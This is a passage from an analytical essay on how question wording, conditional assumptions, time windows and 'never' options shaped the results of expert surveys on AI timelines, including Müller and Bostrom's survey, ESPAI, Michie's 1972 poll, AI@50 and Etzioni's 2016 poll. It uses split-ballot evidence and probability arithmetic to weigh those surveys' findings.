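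Müller and Bostrom's conclusion that the experts think superintelligence is likely to come in a few decades depends on both the chance of HLMI by a given date and the chance that superintelligence follows. A respondent who gave the median answer to every question would see a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 and a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI. If the 75% applies whenever HLMI arrives, the chance of HLMI by 2040 followed by superintelligence within 30 years is 37.5%. The total chance of superintelligence by 2070 would be somewhat higher, because HLMI could also arrive after 2040 with superintelligence soon after. So the conclusion may be roughly right if "a few decades" can mean nearly sixty years. But Müller and Bostrom don't show this calculation, and a reader who sees only the 75% will probably imagine a stronger and earlier forecast. Even the 2040 date is conditional,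 since question 2 told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Calculating the probability for an imaginary median respondent can also give a different result from calculating it for each person and averaging. Suppose one respondent is certain of HLMI and gives superintelligence a 90% chance if HLMI arrives, while another gives 10% for each. Their probabilities of both happening are 90% and 1%, which average 45.5%. Multiplying the group's average answers (55% and 50%) gives only 27.5%. Slate Star Codex (2017) faced this problem when combining several published results from the 2016 ESPAI survey, and acknowledged lacking the individual data to show how the answers were related.

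Müller and Bostrom could have avoided much of this by also asking each respondent how likely HLMI was to exist at all. Anyone could then have calculated the probability of the sequence for each respondent.

### What can a non-believer answer?

The defence of conditional questions works well for the researcher who gives HLMI a 20% chance, but less well for someone who is completely certain that HLMI will never exist. For that person, P(A) is zero, so P(A and B) is also zero, and the formula divides zero by zero, which is undefined. Under this definition, they have no probability to enter in question 3.

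People can reason about things they consider impossible. A physicist who is sure that nothing travels faster than light can still discuss what would follow if something did. But she has to decide which other parts of physics to give up, and her answer will depend on that choice.

J. Mark Bishop felt forced to enter zero in question 3, which is conditional on HLMI existing. He thought that no algorithm could have overall understanding, and this was his main reason for expecting machines to fall short of people. Supposing that HLMI exists means supposing that he is wrong about this, and it is then no longer clear why machines should stop at the human level. He could have entered 90% without contradicting himself. By entering zero, he would be relying on the belief he was asked to set aside.

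A 0% answer is hard to interpret when the question tells people to assume HLMI. One person may enter it because they think HLMI is impossible, and another because they expect HLMI but think machines will never get far beyond it. Only the second person has answered the question Müller and Bostrom asked. Someone who thinks HLMI is impossible but follows the instructions and enters 90% looks like an enthusiast in the results. Two people with the same opinion of HLMI can therefore move the average in opposite directions, which is roughly what worried Ziemke.

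Respondents who think the definition of HLMI is confused have a slightly different problem. If they don't know what "most human professions" covers, they don't know exactly what the question tells them to assume. They can choose a meaning and answer on that basis, but then two respondents who both say 75% may be assuming different events.

Question 4 gave non-believers even less room. Its percentages had to add up to 100%, so they could not enter 0% for every outcome. The obvious choice for them was "more or less neutral". Survey researchers have found that people without an opinion tend to pick a middle answer. The neutral outcome got its highest average share, 23%, in the PT-AI group, where criticism of AI was common, and its lowest, 12%, in the AGI group. Non-believers choosing the middle answer could explain this, but so could philosophers expecting the good and bad effects to balance.

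Respondents might also have objected by leaving the menus untouched, but Müller and Bostrom don't report how many did. One hint that some did is that the average shares on PT-AI's results page add up to 110%, while those in the paper add up to 100%. Blank entries could cause this if one calculation counted them as zeros and the other left them out, but neither source explains the gap.

The later ESPAI surveys use the same kind of assumption, with their stricter definition of HLMI. Grace and colleagues report that participants could skip every question except one, which told them to assume that HLMI would exist and asked how good or bad it would be in the long run. Everyone who saw this question answered it, which Grace and colleagues attribute to the survey probably not letting them continue otherwise. The full response rate therefore doesn't show that everyone accepted the assumption.

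Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to take part, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. One of his complaints was that some questions told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which not every AI researcher sees as a given. He thought people could use almost any answer to such questions to support alarming conclusions. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. Her reply gives a good reason to ask about the risk, but it doesn't explain why the questions should assume HLMI.

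ESPAI also includes a question about catastrophe that doesn't mention HLMI, which provides a rough check on this complaint. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the median respondent assigned 5% to an extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI. When a subset of respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, without that assumption, the median was also 5%. If the assumption had greatly inflated the answers, the first figure should have been higher than the second.

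But this is weak evidence, because the two questions describe the bad outcome differently, and respondents who are nearly certain of HLMI should give about the same answer to both. Respondents may also not be calculating very carefully. A third question asked about the same catastrophe happening specifically because humans could not control AI. Its median answer was 10%, higher than for the broader question, although a narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one that includes it. AI Impacts points out that different random groups answered these two questions, so the difference could be noise. It could also be a known error of judgement, in which a more specific story seems more likely because it is easier to picture.

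### Would a "don't know" option have helped?

Ziemke wanted the survey to offer more answer options. The best evidence on the effect of adding options comes from political polls, and it concerns "don't know" rather than "I reject your assumption".

The usual method is the split-ballot test, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser were among the first to study "don't know" options in this way. In 1979 they found that many people were "floaters", who answer "don't know" if the form offers it but otherwise give an opinion (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024, *Estimating public opinion from surveys*). A floater's opinion may be a real view that the person would rather not work out or reveal, or it may be a guess.

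Pollsters mostly came to favour the first explanation. Jon Krosnick and colleagues analysed interviews from around 1990 and concluded in 2002 that a "don't know" option gives people an excuse to avoid thinking, so the survey loses real answers and the remaining ones are no better. Many polling organisations now leave the option out. However, later studies of factual questions found that people who answer "don't know" mostly don't know the answer.

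Elkjær and Wlezien tested this again with 4,810 American adults from an online panel. They asked whether people supported or opposed policies on eight issues, including abortion, the minimum wage and the estate tax. Everyone could skip questions, but only a randomly chosen group was offered "don't know". They expected people without an opinion to guess if they weren't offered that option, which would pull the results towards an even split. For example, if 60% of the people with an opinion support a policy and the one fifth of the sample without an opinion picks an answer at random, the poll will show 58% support.

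Offering a "don't know" option changed the estimate of public opinion on only some of the issues, generally by one to three percentage points. The option mattered most on obscure issues and for people who knew little about politics, and it could noticeably change the apparent gap between groups, such as richer and poorer respondents. People who had the option and still gave an opinion were more confident in that opinion. One participant answered "don't know" about the estate tax and later got the same question without that option. The participant wrote to the researchers that the second answer should count as "forced and therefore invalid".

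These results may not carry over to AI researchers. Elkjær and Wlezien asked the general public to support or oppose a policy, while Müller and Bostrom asked experts for a probability, which already lets them express doubt. But nobody is well informed about what happens after HLMI, so question 3 is more like the obscure issues, where the option mattered more, than like abortion.

A non-believer like Bishop has a firm opinion, so a "don't know" option does not suit him. He needs an answer such as "I do not accept the assumption", and the effect of adding one could be much larger than three points. If the 30 people who ticked "No method will ever contribute" all entered 0% in question 3 and would all have chosen the new answer instead, the mean would have risen by 13 points.

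### A question that begins with an argument

ESPAI also has a question that presents an argument before asking for an opinion. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) uses the same wording as the later surveys. Participants read that "some people have argued" that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster over less than five years. This is a version of the intelligence explosion, the idea that AI which improves AI would advance at a runaway pace. Participants then choose how likely the argument is to be "broadly correct" from five bands, ranging from "quite unlikely (0–20%)" to "quite likely (81–100%)".

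The question includes no counterargument, although some are well known. For instance, research also takes experiments, computing power and factories, which might not speed up as fast as the thinking does. The five answer bands don't include "don't know" either.

In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was "about even chance". This sounds like a group of people who are unsure, but the full results for 2022 show a divided one:

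| How likely the argument is to be broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% |

In 2022, 46% of respondents thought the argument unlikely to be correct, 33% thought it likely, and about a fifth chose the middle band, "about even". AI Impacts summarises these results by noting that 54% put the chance at about even or higher. But 67% also put it at about even or lower, since both totals include the middle band.

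Readers also tend to treat these answers as a forecast of an intelligence explosion. The argument claims only that a feedback loop "could" make progress ten times faster, and only if AI does nearly all research. Someone could be 90% sure this is correct and still think the speed-up probably won't happen. But a figure caption by Grace and colleagues presents the answers as the likelihood that progress "becomes" more than ten times faster within five years of HLMI. A 2017 Slate Star Codex post went further, taking the 2016 results to mean that 40% of experts saw a better-than-even chance of AI suddenly becoming vastly more intelligent than humans. The question was not about that. A separate ESPAI question covers AI becoming vastly better than humans at all professions, and its median answer for the first two years after HLMI was 10%.

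The argument may have led people to agree with it. One way to look for this effect is to compare the answers with those to another ESPAI question, which gives no argument and asks directly how likely a dramatic speed-up is, "e.g. by a factor of ten". The median answer was 20% for within two years of HLMI and 80% for within thirty. If the probability rises steadily between those points, it is about 26% at five years, well below "about even". Persuasion might explain the difference, but so might the word "could", which makes the argument easier to accept than a forecast, and the comparison can't separate these two explanations.

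Text placed before a question can have a large effect, even if it contains no argument about AI. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some unlikely events gave answers almost a million times lower than the others. AI Impacts adds that one of the examples was the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and that these people also had to answer in the form "1 in X", so the examples may not account for the whole difference. It knows of no other study that has found such an effect, and AI researchers are more used to numbers than most people, so they may be less affected.

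ESPAI's respondents did not accept everything they read. Another question in the 2022 survey presents the AI researcher Stuart Russell's argument that a capable machine with slightly wrong goals could be dangerous, again without a counterargument. When asked whether the argument pointed to an important problem, 82% chose one of the three "Yes" answers and 18% chose one of the two "No" answers. But only 27% thought that working on the problem now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, and 40% thought it was less valuable. Many respondents evidently agreed with the argument but did not conclude that the problem should take priority.

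A split-ballot test would show how much the intelligence explosion argument influences the answers. One group could read the argument, another the argument with a counterargument, and a third only the claim that progress might become ten times faster. AI Impacts already gives random groups different versions of many other questions, but its 2022 questionnaire has only one version of this one.

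## What do the two-year and thirty-year windows do to the answers?

Question 3 also fixes the periods respondents must consider. Müller and Bostrom do not explain why they chose 2 and 30 years, and the form had no place for respondents to say what they expected after 5, 15 or 50 years.

A respondent's full opinion would be a curve showing the chance that superintelligence will have arrived by each year after HLMI. The curve never falls, since anything that happens within two years also happens within 30. Question 3 records its height only at two and 30 years, and very different curves can pass through the same two points. Suppose three people all enter 10% and 75%. Anna thinks machines will probably redesign themselves in the third year, so her curve reaches 70% by the end of that year and hardly rises afterwards. Ben expects steady progress, and his curve passes 50% after about 15 years.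 Carla thinks superintelligence will need factories and power stations that take decades to build, so her curve is still at 15% after 25 years. The differences between these forecasts would matter a great deal to a government.

Müller and Bostrom write that AI will move on from human ability to superintelligence "in 2 years (10%) to 30 years (75%)". These figures put a 10% probability on the move taking up to 2 years, 65% on it taking between 2 and 30 years, and 25% on it taking more than 30 years or never happening. The wording obscures this because it looks like a range with an early end and a late end.

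Drawing a curve from a few answers always takes some guesswork. For the date of HLMI, ESPAI collects three pairs of years and probabilities from each respondent, and Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to them. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that fitting and combining these curves both require judgement calls. With only two points per person, the curve depends even more on the assumptions of the analyst or reader.

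### One belief, several headlines

The simplest curve comes from assuming a constant chance: however long the world has already waited, superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in the next two years. If that chance is 10%, there is a 90% chance of still waiting after two years and a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of still waiting after four. Thirty years contain fifteen two-year periods, so the chance that superintelligence arrives within them is

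1 − 0.9^15 = 79%

The same reasoning gives a 41% chance within 10 years, 65% within 20 and over 99% within 100. The chance passes 50% at about 13 years.

A researcher who believes this would answer "probably not" if the survey asked about 10 years and "probably" if it asked about 20, without having changed her mind. A journalist could accurately report her as either a sceptic or a believer.

The abstract of Müller and Bostrom's paper says that experts expect superintelligence, and it mentions only the thirty-year window. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reports the 2016 ESPAI results, says that researchers see explosive progress after HLMI as "possible but improbable". Its main text gives only two-year figures: a median of 10% for AI vastly better than humans at all tasks, and 20% for explosive technological improvement. The 80% that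 respondents gave for such improvement within thirty years is in a supplementary table. The two-year window is a reasonable choice for a paragraph about explosions, and the two papers used different definitions of HLMI. But the two-year median for superintelligence was 10% in both surveys, so much of the contrast between the summaries comes from which window they mention.

The constant-chance rule also gives a rough way to compare the answers for the two windows in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The table gives the 30-year figure that the rule predicts from each group's 2-year median.

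| Group | Median for 2 years | Predicted for 30 years | Actual median for 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 15% | 91% | 90% |
| PT-AI | 10% | 79% | 60% |
| EETN | 5% | 54% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 5% | 54% | 50% |
| All | 10% | 79% | 75% |

The prediction is within four points for every group except PT-AI. The AGI group and the TOP100 were 40 points apart on the 30-year window, but only 10 points apart on the 2-year one. Under the rule, a 15% chance every two years and a 5% chance every two years produce a large gap after 30 years, which then narrows as both cumulative chances approach 100%. After a century they would be at almost 100% and 92%. If Müller and Bostrom had asked about 2 and 100 years, the two groups might have seemed to agree fairly well.

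The medians for the two windows need not describe any one person's belief. Suppose three people answer 0%, 10% and 50% for two years and, in the same order, 60%, 20% and 90% for thirty years. The medians are 10% and 60%, the same as PT-AI's, but nobody gave that pair of answers. The person who answered 10% for two years gave the lowest figure of the three for thirty years.

This limits what the table can prove. If every member of a group believed in a constant chance, whoever gave the middle answer for 2 years would also give the middle answer for 30, and the prediction would be almost exactly right. PT-AI's 60% therefore suggests that some of its members did not believe in a constant chance. But a good match in the other groups does not show that their members did, because different beliefs can happen to produce matching medians. Rounding also makes a large difference. A two-year median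 of 6% would have predicted PT-AI's 60% correctly, and many people who think something is unlikely will enter 5% or 10% without considering 6%.

The means are no better as a test of the constant-chance rule, which could hold for every person in a group and still fail badly for the average. The mean for 2 years was 19%, for which the rule predicts 96% within 30 years, but the actual mean was 62%. Disagreement alone could cause such a gap. Suppose half of a group enters 0% for 2 years and the other half enters 38%, for a mean of 19%. Under the rule, the first half would enter 0% for 30 years and the second half nearly 100%, for a mean of 50%.

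### Could the windows suggest an answer?

Besides hiding part of what people think, the windows might also change what they report. Schwarz (1990) describes an older theory called question constraint, in which respondents assume they must choose from the answers offered. According to this theory, the options distort the results only if they leave out the true answer. Question 3 would then cause little distortion for anyone who accepts the assumption of HLMI, since it offers every whole percentage.

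Schwarz thought this was only part of the explanation, because a survey is also a kind of conversation. Schwarz (1991) explains that respondents take the range of options as a sign of what the researcher knows or expects. They assume that the middle of the range is about average and that the two ends are for unusual people.

The evidence comes from two experiments on watching television, which Schwarz, Hippler and Deutsch reported in 1985 in *Response scales*. The first had 132 adult participants and the second had 79 employees. Participants chose a category on a scale to report how much television they watched each day. One version of the scale started at up to half an hour, and the other covered longer times and ended at more than four and a half hours. People who got the scale with the shorter times reported watching less television and estimated that other people watched less too. In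 the first experiment, they then rated television as more important in their lives. In the second, they reported less satisfaction with the variety of their leisure activities. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that people had inferred the average from the scale and compared themselves with it.

How strongly a scale affects people may depend on how easily the answer comes to mind. Volker Stocké tested this for questions about how often or how long people do things, using the time they took to reply. Of the reply-time measures he compared, a person's reply time relative to their own average speed best predicted the scale's influence. AI researchers might rely more on clues in the question than Schwarz's participants did, because most people have at least some memory of last night's television, while nobody has any memory of the years after HLMI.

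In question 3, a respondent who has never thought about the matter might take "2 years" and "30 years" as a clue that the experts at Oxford regard 2 years as very fast and 30 as rather slow. He would then assume that the typical forecast lies between them, and enter a low number for the first window and a high one for the second. If the form had asked about 30 and 300 years, the same person might have taken 30 years as the fast case and given it 10%.

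The answers from all four groups fit this explanation and a sincere forecast equally well, since each group's median was 15% or less for 2 years and 50% or more for 30. The television experiments also differ from question 3, because their numbers were the possible answers, whereas the numbers in question 3 are part of what it asks. A person who watches three hours of television should give the same answer on either scale, but a person should give different percentages for 30 and 300 years.

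Numbers on a form can also affect answers through anchoring, the tendency to start an estimate from a number already in mind and adjust too little from it. Müller and Bostrom's form places the box for 2 years to the left of the box for 30. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* also lists both windows under one question, with two years first. Somebody who has just entered 10% for two years may work upwards from there and stop too early. If the chance is constant over time, 10% within two years implies 79% within thirty, and an increase that large may seem excessive to a person who isn't doing the arithmetic.

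There is little direct evidence of anchoring in forecasts about AI. The closest is the experiment by Karger and colleagues on estimates of existential risk, but it also changed the answer format. The direction of any bias in question 3 is also unclear. If respondents read 30 years as the slow end of the range, that would raise their answers for the longer window, while anchoring on their two-year answer would lower them.

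### Dividing up the possibilities

Psychologists have also studied how answers depend on the way a form divides the possible outcomes. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the weather is asked for the chance that Sunday will be the hottest day of next week. They could say 50%, reasoning that Sunday either will be the hottest or won't, or 14%, reasoning that it is one of seven days.

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found that participants' estimates leaned systematically towards equal shares for all the events on the list, even when they knew something about those events. Fox and Clemen suggest that people begin by giving each event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The result is partition dependence, in which the probability people give an event depends on how the form divides up the alternatives. *Interior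 Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, a paper on ways to reduce the bias, describes an estimate as a weighted mixture of a person's real support for an event and a prior belief in equal shares.

If answers mix belief with equal shares, the choice of windows could change them. The windows of 2 and 30 years divide the future into three parts: the first 2 years, the next 28, and everything later, including never. Two of these parts fall within 30 years, so equal shares give superintelligence by then a 67% chance. Adding a 100-year window would make four parts, two of them within 30 years, and lower that figure to 50%. Adding a 10-year window instead would raise it to 75%. Suppose a respondent believes the chance is 80%, but equal shares make up 30% of her answer. She would enter 76% on the actual form, 71% if it also asked about 100 years, and 78.5% if it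 also asked about 10 years instead.

These shifts are small, and the bias may not have been strong in question 3. Respondents entered a running total for each window rather than dividing 100% among periods, and they may have thought of each window as a yes-or-no question, in which case an even split would be 50% for both. The two-year medians of 5% to 15% are far below both 50% and the 33% that three equal parts would give, so most respondents did not spread their probability evenly. The TOP100's median of exactly 50% for 30 years is harder to interpret. It could be a considered forecast, or it could partly come from people who entered 50% to mean they had no idea.

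Question 4 resembles the tasks in this research more closely, because respondents did have to divide 100% among a list of outcomes. An even split would give each of the five outcomes 20%, and every average for all respondents was within eight points of that. Two of the five outcomes are bad, so an even split would put 40% on bad results. If the form had offered only one bad outcome alongside the other three, an even split would have put 25% there. The list may therefore partly explain Müller and Bostrom's one-in-three chance that things turn out badly. It can't fully explain that figure, since the EETN group gave an extremely bad outcome only 6% and the TOP100 group gave a good outcome 40%. Unbiased respondents with strong and opposite opinions can also produce averages close to 20%.

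*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* reports a replication of a 2003 study by Fox and Rottenstreich, which found that small changes in wording could shift estimates by suggesting a different way to divide the possibilities. The researchers preregistered their criteria for success and judged the replication mostly successful. The effect, called partition dependence, appeared again in several of the original scenarios but was weaker, and one scenario and one whole study gave no consistent support for it. The bias therefore seems to be real but smaller than the first results suggested.

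### The same windows in 2016, 2022 and 2023

ESPAI adopted the two-year and thirty-year windows and has kept them. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), each participant received one of three questions about an intelligence explosion. One was about the feedback-loop argument, and the other two used the windows. The median answers were as follows.

| What happens after HLMI | Window | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
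|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than humans at all professions | 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans at all professions | 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Dramatic speed-up in technological progress | 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatic speed-up in technological progress | 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In 2023, the medians for AI vastly better than humans came from 282 answers and the medians for the speed-up came from 298, each from only about a tenth of the participants.

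AI Impacts presents the results on vastly better AI under the heading "Probability of superintelligence", but the question explains "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". A machine that did every job only slightly better than people do, at a thousandth of the price, would qualify. Another question in the 2016 questionnaire told participants that the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 8,000 in thirty. HLMI is cheaper than human workers by definition, so a respondent who expected the trend to last and took the question literally should have been nearly certain of "vastly cheaper" machines within 30 years, at least for work where computing is the main cost. The medians of 50% and 60% suggest that many respondents were thinking about ability rather than price, or expected the trend to end.

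ESPAI's medians also fit a constant chance less well than Müller and Bostrom's. If the chance were constant, 10% within two years would imply 79% within thirty, but the medians were 50% and then 60%. For the speed-up, 20% would imply 96%, but the median was 80%. Taken at face value, the answers suggest that respondents think superintelligence is more likely to arrive in the first two years after HLMI than in any later two-year period. To get from 10% to 60%, the chance has to fall to between 5% and 6% for every two years after the first two. That makes sense for someone who thinks a rapid takeoff will either begin at once or meet some obstacle. But the same figures would appear if people used 10% to mean "unlikely" and 60% to mean "more likely than not", without checking whether the two were consistent.

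The results changed surprisingly little between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, and three of the four medians in the table stayed the same. Over the same period, language models went from a research topic to products used by millions, and the year by which respondents as a group saw an even chance of HLMI moved from 2061 to 2047.

One explanation is that researchers have a settled opinion about what would follow HLMI. Because the question is conditional, they could keep that opinion while changing their minds about when HLMI will arrive. ChatGPT might convince someone that HLMI is close without changing what they expect in the thirty years after it. The matching medians are also unlikely to be an accident of who replied, since AI Impacts invited authors from two venues in 2016 and 2022 and from six in 2023.

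The other explanation is that the question keeps producing the same answers. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts used almost identical questions every year so that it could report changes accurately. This is good practice for measuring change, because a constant bias does not affect the comparison. But a biased question would also give stable results, so we cannot tell from the stability whether people would still have answered 10% and 60% if the question had named other windows.

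The windows alone do not determine the answers. In all of these surveys, respondents gave the speed-up higher probabilities than vastly better AI, although both questions used the same windows in the same order. In 2023 respondents received one question or the other at random, so the gap of 10 points at 2 years and 20 points at 30 years very probably arose because they were responding to what the questions describe.

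The median can also stay the same while opinions change. Most people give probabilities in round numbers, so the median tends to stay on one round number and then jump to the next. Suppose that, of 100 people, 45 answer below 10%, 20 answer exactly 10% and 35 answer above it. If ten people then move from below 10% to above it, the median is still 10%. For the same reason, the rise from 50% to 60% might reflect a small shift in opinion near the middle. Opinions also varied widely. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found that the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25% for vastly better AI within two years, and from 5% to 50% for explosive technological improvement.

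### How to test the windows

A split-ballot test could measure how much the windows matter, but neither Müller and Bostrom nor AI Impacts has run one, and no other survey of AI researchers seems to have either. Grace and colleagues list the ESPAI questions that came in two framings, one with fixed years and one with fixed probabilities. The list covers the questions about when AI will manage particular tasks, when HLMI will arrive and when machines will be able to take over occupations, but not those about the years after HLMI.

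ESPAI once varied a window by mistake. In the fixed-years framing, most questions ask about 10, 20 and 50 years, but the HLMI question asks about 10, 20 and 40. Grace and colleagues kept the discrepancy so that the surveys would stay comparable. It can't show how the window affects answers, because no group received the HLMI question with 50 years.

The 2023 survey did randomise a different window. Some participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no time limit. Others answered the same question with the words "within the next 100 years" added. AI Impacts reports a median of 5% for both versions, and means of 16.2% without the limit and 14.4% with it. Perhaps respondents thought that nearly all of the danger lies in this century, or many of them paid little attention to the time limit. A century is so long that we can infer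 little from this result about the difference between 2 years and 30.

A proper test would include the 30-year window for every group and vary only the other windows. One group would get the original 2 and 30 years, a second 30 years alone, a third 30 and 300 years, and a fourth 2, 10 and 30 years. If respondents are reporting views they already hold, all four groups should give about the same answer for 30 years.

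If answers differ between forms, the pattern of the differences would help to explain why. People who treat the range of windows as a clue should give a lower probability for 30 years when the other window is 300 years than when it is two. Partition dependence predicts the same drop, but it also predicts a higher 30-year answer when the form adds a 10-year window without changing either end of the range. If people anchor on a low two-year answer, they should give lower 30-year answers on the original form than on one that asks only about 30 years, while partition dependence predicts the opposite.

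Such a test would need a fairly large sample, because opinions on this question vary widely. The standard deviation of Müller and Bostrom's 30-year answers was 35 percentage points. With that much variation, each group would need about 190 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between two averages. Müller and Bostrom had 170 responses in total, so with two equal groups they could have reliably detected only differences of about 15 points or more. AI Impacts received 879 answers to its three intelligence explosion questions in 2023, which would have been enough for all four groups if it had asked only one of those questions that year.

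## What changes when "never" and open-ended answers are offered?

Answers to questions about dates also depend on the options offered, especially the latest ones. If the last option is "more than 50 years", someone who expects human-level AI in 200 years has to choose the same answer as someone who thinks it will never arrive.

The oldest known poll on the subject asked 67 computer scientists in 1972 when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Michie (1973) published the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* as a graph with points at 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years, but none for "never". He remarked that there was no objective basis for such predictions, only opinions to collect. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

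Müller and Bostrom list the five results as 0%, 1%, 17%, 19% and 25%, which add up to only 62%. These are probably numbers of people, since Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 answers. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts*, takes the percentages from another publication of 1973: 27% expected adult-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. (The total is 101% because of rounding.)

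Grace puts the median at 50 years, which is longer than in almost all later surveys, but notes that people who expected 35 years may have rounded up. If the answers in the 20-to-50 band were spread evenly, the median would be about 42 years.

No computer could match an adult at everything when the fifty years ended in 2022, so the 59% who chose 50 years or less were too optimistic. The other 42% have been right so far, but we don't know whether each of them expected success later, such as in 2030, or agreed with Dreyfus that the whole project was hopeless.

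The poll also makes the researchers of that time look more cautious than Dreyfus's quotations do. Only about one person in the poll expected adult-level machines within ten years, whereas leading researchers in the *Life* article Dreyfus cited reportedly gave estimates of three to fifteen years. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust that article. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky denied saying what it attributed to him, and its author called Alan Turing "Ronald".

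### "Never" at Dartmouth

AI@50 was a conference at Dartmouth College in July 2006, fifty years after the summer workshop there that launched AI as a field. One of its aims, according to Moor (2006), in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*, was to project where AI was going. Over three days, participants used wireless devices to vote on 39 multiple-choice questions. Müller was there, and he and Bostrom later obtained the results from the organisers and published three of them. Two of the three questions had the same answer list, which included "never":

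| Earliest date | Machines simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence (123 votes) | We understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought (110 votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 5% | 11% |
| 11 to 25 years | 2% | 14% |
| 26 to 50 years | 11% | 22% |
| More than 50 years | 41% | 40% |
| Never | 41% | 14% |

If the first question's options had ended at "more than 50 years", as Michie's did, that answer might have received 100 of the 123 votes. A reader could then have concluded that four in five participants thought the goal was distant but reachable, although half of those 100 people thought machines would never reach it.

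The results also depend on whether the analysis includes people who answered "never." Of all 123 voters, 19% expected success within 50 years. Counting only those who gave a date raises the share to 32%.

The 41% of participants who answered "never" to the first question did not necessarily all think AI was impossible. Fifty people chose "never" on that question, but only 15 did on the question about the brain's architecture, which had 13 fewer votes. If everyone who voted on the second question also voted on the first, at least 22 people said "never" to simulating every aspect of intelligence but gave a date for understanding the brain well enough to simulate thought. These answers are compatible because the first question asked about "every other aspect" of intelligence, so doubt about a single aspect is enough to justify "never". AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports Muehlhauser's suggestion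 that some voters may have counted consciousness as one of those aspects.

The third question, about understanding the brain's basic operations, had slightly different answer options. The last dated option was "within the next 100 years or more", which excludes only "never". It received 29% of the 89 votes, and "never" received 21%.

The difference between the 1972 and 2006 results can't measure the effect of offering "never", because the 2006 question set a harder target and the voters were different. Many of the voters at Dartmouth in 2006 were probably students, though the audience also included prominent researchers and all the surviving members of the 1956 workshop.

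### Etzioni's poll

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to correct the impression that Bostrom's book had made. In early March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it has recognized for significant and sustained contributions to the field. Etzioni published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*.

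Etzioni defined superintelligence for the fellows, citing Bostrom, as "an intellect that is much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, "including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills". He then asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the fellows seem to have chosen from four answers, though they may have typed in numbers that Etzioni grouped later.

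Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41%. None chose the next 10 years, 6 (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose "never". In *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, Etzioni combined the last two groups and wrote that for 92.5% of the respondents, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

His poll had some advantages over Müller and Bostrom's. It reached 80 leading researchers, compared with 29 in the TOP100 group, and had a higher response rate. He asked about superintelligence directly, without telling respondents to assume HLMI first. Although the word "when" suggests that superintelligence will come, fellows who disagreed could choose "never", and twenty did. Question 3 of the Müller–Bostrom survey had no equivalent answer. The result was also a fair reply to newspaper headlines about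 killer AI, since none of the 80 expected superintelligence within ten years.

Etzioni also criticised the earlier survey, complaining that Bostrom gave neither the response rates nor the question wording and did not account for relying on data collected in Greece. Bostrom's book may omit the rates and wording, but his paper with Müller gives both. The complaint about Greece is also weak, because the Greek association supplied only 26 of the 170 replies and its medians were close to those of the TOP100. Removing those replies would give even more weight to the AGI conferences in Oxford, whose members expected HLMI earliest. But Etzioni was right to ask whether Bostrom's figures represented leading researchers, because most respondents were not in the TOP100 group.

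Etzioni was less careful with his own results. "More than 25 years" covers any date from 2041 on. One fellow who chose it might have been thinking of 2045, while another commented, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, reports that many would have answered "several centuries from now" if they could have. That answer would have supported Etzioni's case much better, but because he didn't offer it, nobody knows how many of the 54 fellows who chose "more than 25 years" had centuries in mind.

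### Dafoe and Russell's reply

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell was one of the 54 fellows who had chosen "more than 25 years", and he did not accept that this made him unconcerned. Their two main objections were that Etzioni had not asked about danger and that his results agreed with the survey he meant to refute.

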